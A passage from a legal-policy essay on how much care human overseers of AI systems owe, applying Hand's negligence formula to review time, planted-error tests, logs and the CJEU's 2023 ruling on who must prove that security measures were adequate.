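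Tiredness strengthens the case for adding a person. If one reviewer worked the full ten hours and her catch rate fell from 70% to 40% halfway through, she would miss 2.7 errors a day. Two fresh people working five hours each would miss 1.8. Splitting the work this way would save €450 a day without adding paid hours.

Better software can change the standard too. Suppose a tool picks out 50 doubtful decisions that contain five of the six errors, and the catch rates stay the same. Giving each doubtful decision ten minutes instead of three is now worthwhile, because it costs an extra €233 and saves €375. For the other 150, one minute is enough. The whole review takes 650 minutes and misses 1.35 errors, for a total cost of about €1,108. A deployer that still gave every decision three minutes would be using its staff's time badly, even though three minutes was the right standard before it had the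 tool.

### When nobody can check the answer

The example depends on reviewers catching more errors when they have more time. Htin objects that they often don't, and gives the example of a doctor who has to confirm a tumour that only the AI can detect. He says the burden then approaches infinity and the formula is void, though he notes that others would conclude that the doctor is not negligent.

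The doctor does not seem to owe extra minutes of checking that would prevent no harm. The burden of precaution is undefined only if checking the output is the only possible precaution, and other precautions have ordinary prices. Suppose the hospital could test the system on 1,000 old scans for €20,000, with a 5% chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise do €2 million of harm. The test has an expected benefit of €100,000, so the hospital should run it.

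Htin's more practical worry is that judges who can't say what a reasonable overseer would have done will reason backwards from the accident, as the mock jurors did in the hindsight experiments. His remedy is to give firms three duties that a court can check:

- Deployers must design the human role around what people can actually do. A sentencing system might make a judge write down her reasoning before it displays a risk score, and staff should practise on simulated failures.
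- Developers must demonstrate that their systems are robust. If a system causes harm that nobody can explain, the court should presume negligence unless the developer proves that it followed a recognised process for managing risk.
- Both must monitor the system after release and report failures. Developers must also repair known faults, which is often cheap because they can send out an update online.

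The third duty would help most in applying the formula. If deployers reported failures and near misses to a central database, courts and insurers would have real figures for P, and a firm could no longer call a well-documented fault unforeseeable.

The other two need more caution. Htin would treat it as a breach to use an opaque system in a high-stakes setting without aids such as maps of the data the model relied on, but the experiment with 220 clinicians suggests that some aids mislead. Under the second duty, the burden is the cost of complying with a standard. A developer could complete all the paperwork and still sell a system that nobody can oversee, so compliance is better treated as evidence of care than as proof of it.

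Htin's focus on developers addresses a weakness that Weil finds in the formula. Courts ask whether someone drove an SUV carefully, but almost never whether a smaller car would have been enough. Similarly, they might ask whether a hospital checked its opaque system carefully, but not whether it should have bought one that was easier to check.

Limiting what a system may do is another precaution that works even when nobody can verify its reasoning. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that no responsible director could authorise an AI agent without measures that limit its authority and let the firm revoke it. They are promoting their own technical architecture for this, but simpler measures have the same advantage. For example, a firm can cap an agent's spending at €1,000 at very little cost and without understanding the agent.

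### What an overseer needs before her effort counts

Three minutes of review helps only if the reviewer can use the time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions an overseer must meet to be effective.

| Condition | Meaning | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does or what follows from it | The stop button is broken, or nobody acts on her objections |
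| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The display is unclear, or she has seconds to decide |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | She is exhausted, or the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due | She has a conflicting role, or is prejudiced against some applicants |

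The first three conditions, in their view, make her morally responsible, and the fourth also makes her effective. But whether she meets the first three depends largely on the deployer and provider. The EDPS gives the example of Polish job centres, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this. An adviser in such an office had very little causal power despite her formal authority.

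Employers influence intentions too. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, management set targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. Sterz and colleagues also warn that accountability can backfire. If an overseer must file a report when she overrides the system but not when she agrees with it, she may let errors through to avoid the report. A deployer could correct this by asking for reasons in a random sample of both overrides and agreements.

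These conditions do not settle how much knowledge or time is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave this vague because the answer differs between, for example, a factory robot and a university admissions tool. Hand's formula can supply the missing amounts. The fourth condition also fits badly into a legal standard of care, which concerns conduct. A reviewer who uses her three minutes properly and catches 70% of the errors has done what the standard requires, even if she is bored.

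### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, compares two ways to check whether a deployer provides these conditions. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has received training. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count the errors the overseers detect and correct.

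Checklists are cheap, but a deployer can tick every item and still have overseers who catch no errors. A list can also grow without end, with items on the overseer's skills, the length of her shifts and much else. Experiments measure more directly whether overseers catch errors, but they require expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, and whether a software update or a change of staff should prompt a new one. Some errors, such as unfair decisions, have no agreed definition, so researchers may disagree about how many an overseer caught.

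Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. This is sensible, but a checklist may give a clear answer even when the overseer catches only 10% of errors. Choosing the method by the type of requirement would be safer. An inspector can check in a minute whether a stop button works, without an experiment, but only a performance test can show whether 24 patients are too many for one nurse. Providers could run such tests once for many customers, which would spare small firms most of the cost.

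They also point out that without concrete standards a firm can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. A deployer can guard against the suspicion that it has done this by writing a dated note in advance, explaining why it chose three minutes per decision and giving the catch rates and costs it relied on. The note would also give a judge a better basis than hindsight for assessing the choice.

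### Planted errors, time records and logs

Airports already test their overseers during ordinary work. Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model, inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. The screener finds out immediately whether she caught each one. The tests keep her alert and record her performance.

A deployer could do the same with the queue of claims by planting two wrong decisions a day for each reviewer and removing them before they take effect. Reviewing the two would take six minutes and cost €4. After ten working days, each reviewer would have faced 20. If the deployer looked into the work of anyone who caught ten or fewer, a reviewer who really catches 70% of errors would be flagged only about 5% of the time, while one who catches 40% would be flagged about 87% of the time.

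Planted errors test only for faults that somebody has thought of, and if they are more obvious than real errors, the results will overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. A reviewer's record of catching 17 out of 20 planted errors is evidence in her favour, but she may still have been careless on the afternoon of the accident.

Agreement rates are much weaker evidence, although auditors often collect them. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. A rate that high does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. In the queue of claims, a perfect reviewer would agree with the system 97% of the time, and one who read nothing would agree 100% of the time. The rate therefore means little unless the auditor also knows how often the system was wrong.

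Time records are better evidence that a reviewer was careless than that she was careful. If a log contains 200 approvals in 40 minutes, she can't have spent three minutes on each. If the same number took ten hours, she had three minutes for each but may not have spent them reading. Asking her to record her own view before she sees the system's answer helps, because the log then contains some of her reasoning, but this takes longer and is impractical in an emergency.

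The most useful logs cover the deployer as well as the overseer. The EDPS suggests that when a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced so many alerts and whether the procedures were good enough, not just why she did not stop the accident. They can answer these questions only if the deployer has kept records of alerts, staffing, breaks and earlier complaints.

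### A firm that has to prove its care

Records matter most when one side will lose without them. In a data security case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered which side that should be. In July 2019 the media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and that personal data had appeared online. The attack affected more than six million people. One of them sued the agency for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

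In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023, case C-340/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that a data breach does not by itself show that an organisation's security measures were inappropriate. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires organisations to reduce the risk of a breach, not to eliminate it. It also requires them to be able to demonstrate that their measures were appropriate, which would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach.

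But the agency, not the claimant, has to prove whether its measures were appropriate. The judges reasoned that this burden encourages organisations to do everything they can to prevent breaches, and that victims' right to compensation would lose much of its effect if they had to prove what went on inside an organisation's computer systems. On Colson's scale, this is an attenuated obligation of result, like the French employer's safety duty.

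The CJEU also explained that a court must identify the risks, then ask whether the measures suited them, given the state of the art and the cost. The court must look beyond the organisation's intentions to what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and what practical effect they had. An expert's report cannot settle the matter automatically, and under the GDPR a certificate or an approved code of conduct is only one element of proof.

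This would be a good model for deployers of AI systems. An insurer sued over a wrong decision would have to produce its calculation that each review takes three minutes, its staffing records and the results of its planted tests. A policy document requiring "careful human review" would not be enough if one person had to review 200 decisions in eight hours. The insurer would win if it could show that the review worked as planned and that the error was among the 30% that careful reviewers miss.

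For now this is mostly an analogy, because the judgment concerns the security of personal data. But it could apply directly to some failures of AI agents. If a university's agent sent the wrong person a confidential draft that included details about patients in a study, the university would probably have to prove that its safeguards were appropriate.

### Whether the overseer should carry the same burden

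The CJEU's reasons for placing the burden of proof on the organisation do not apply well to an individual overseer. The burden encourages whoever chooses the security measures to choose good ones, but an employed reviewer does not choose the software, the number of decisions or the length of her shift. It also spares victims from finding evidence inside an organisation, but victims who sue the organisation already get that benefit. The GDPR places the burden on the body that decides why and how to process the data, which in the Bulgarian case was the tax agency, not the employee who looked after its servers.

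A reviewer who had to prove she was careful would also often lack the evidence. Suppose 100 reviewers have each missed an error, and 90 of them were careful. Half of the careful reviewers and half of the careless ones have records that settle the question, and the rest have none. If the reviewers had to prove their care, 45 careful people would lose. If the claimants had to prove carelessness, five careless people would escape liability. A deployer that loses for lack of records has a reason to keep better ones, but a reviewer usually can't decide what the logs contain.

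The best argument on the other side is that an overseer may be the only person who knows why she did not respond to an alarm. A missed alarm can therefore remain an exception if the deployer first proves that the alarm worked, that she was on duty and that she had time to respond given her workload. She should then have to explain why she didn't respond and hand over any evidence she has. But if her explanation is plausible and the records neither confirm nor refute it, the gap should count against the deployer, because it designed the records.

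A deployer that has to prove its care will want to record everything its overseers do. Constant surveillance is unpleasant, and overseers who expect every planted error they miss to go into a disciplinary file may concentrate on finding those errors rather than real ones. The deployer could reduce both problems by telling staff that it plants errors, using the results mainly to adjust workloads and training, and giving each overseer access to her own records. If it wants to discipline someone, it should have to prove the lapse.

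It is fair to ask overseers who work for themselves to prove that their arrangements were appropriate. A radiologist who owns her practice, buys the AI system and decides how many scans to read in a day has the control and records that a separate deployer would otherwise have, and nobody else was in a position to improve her arrangements.
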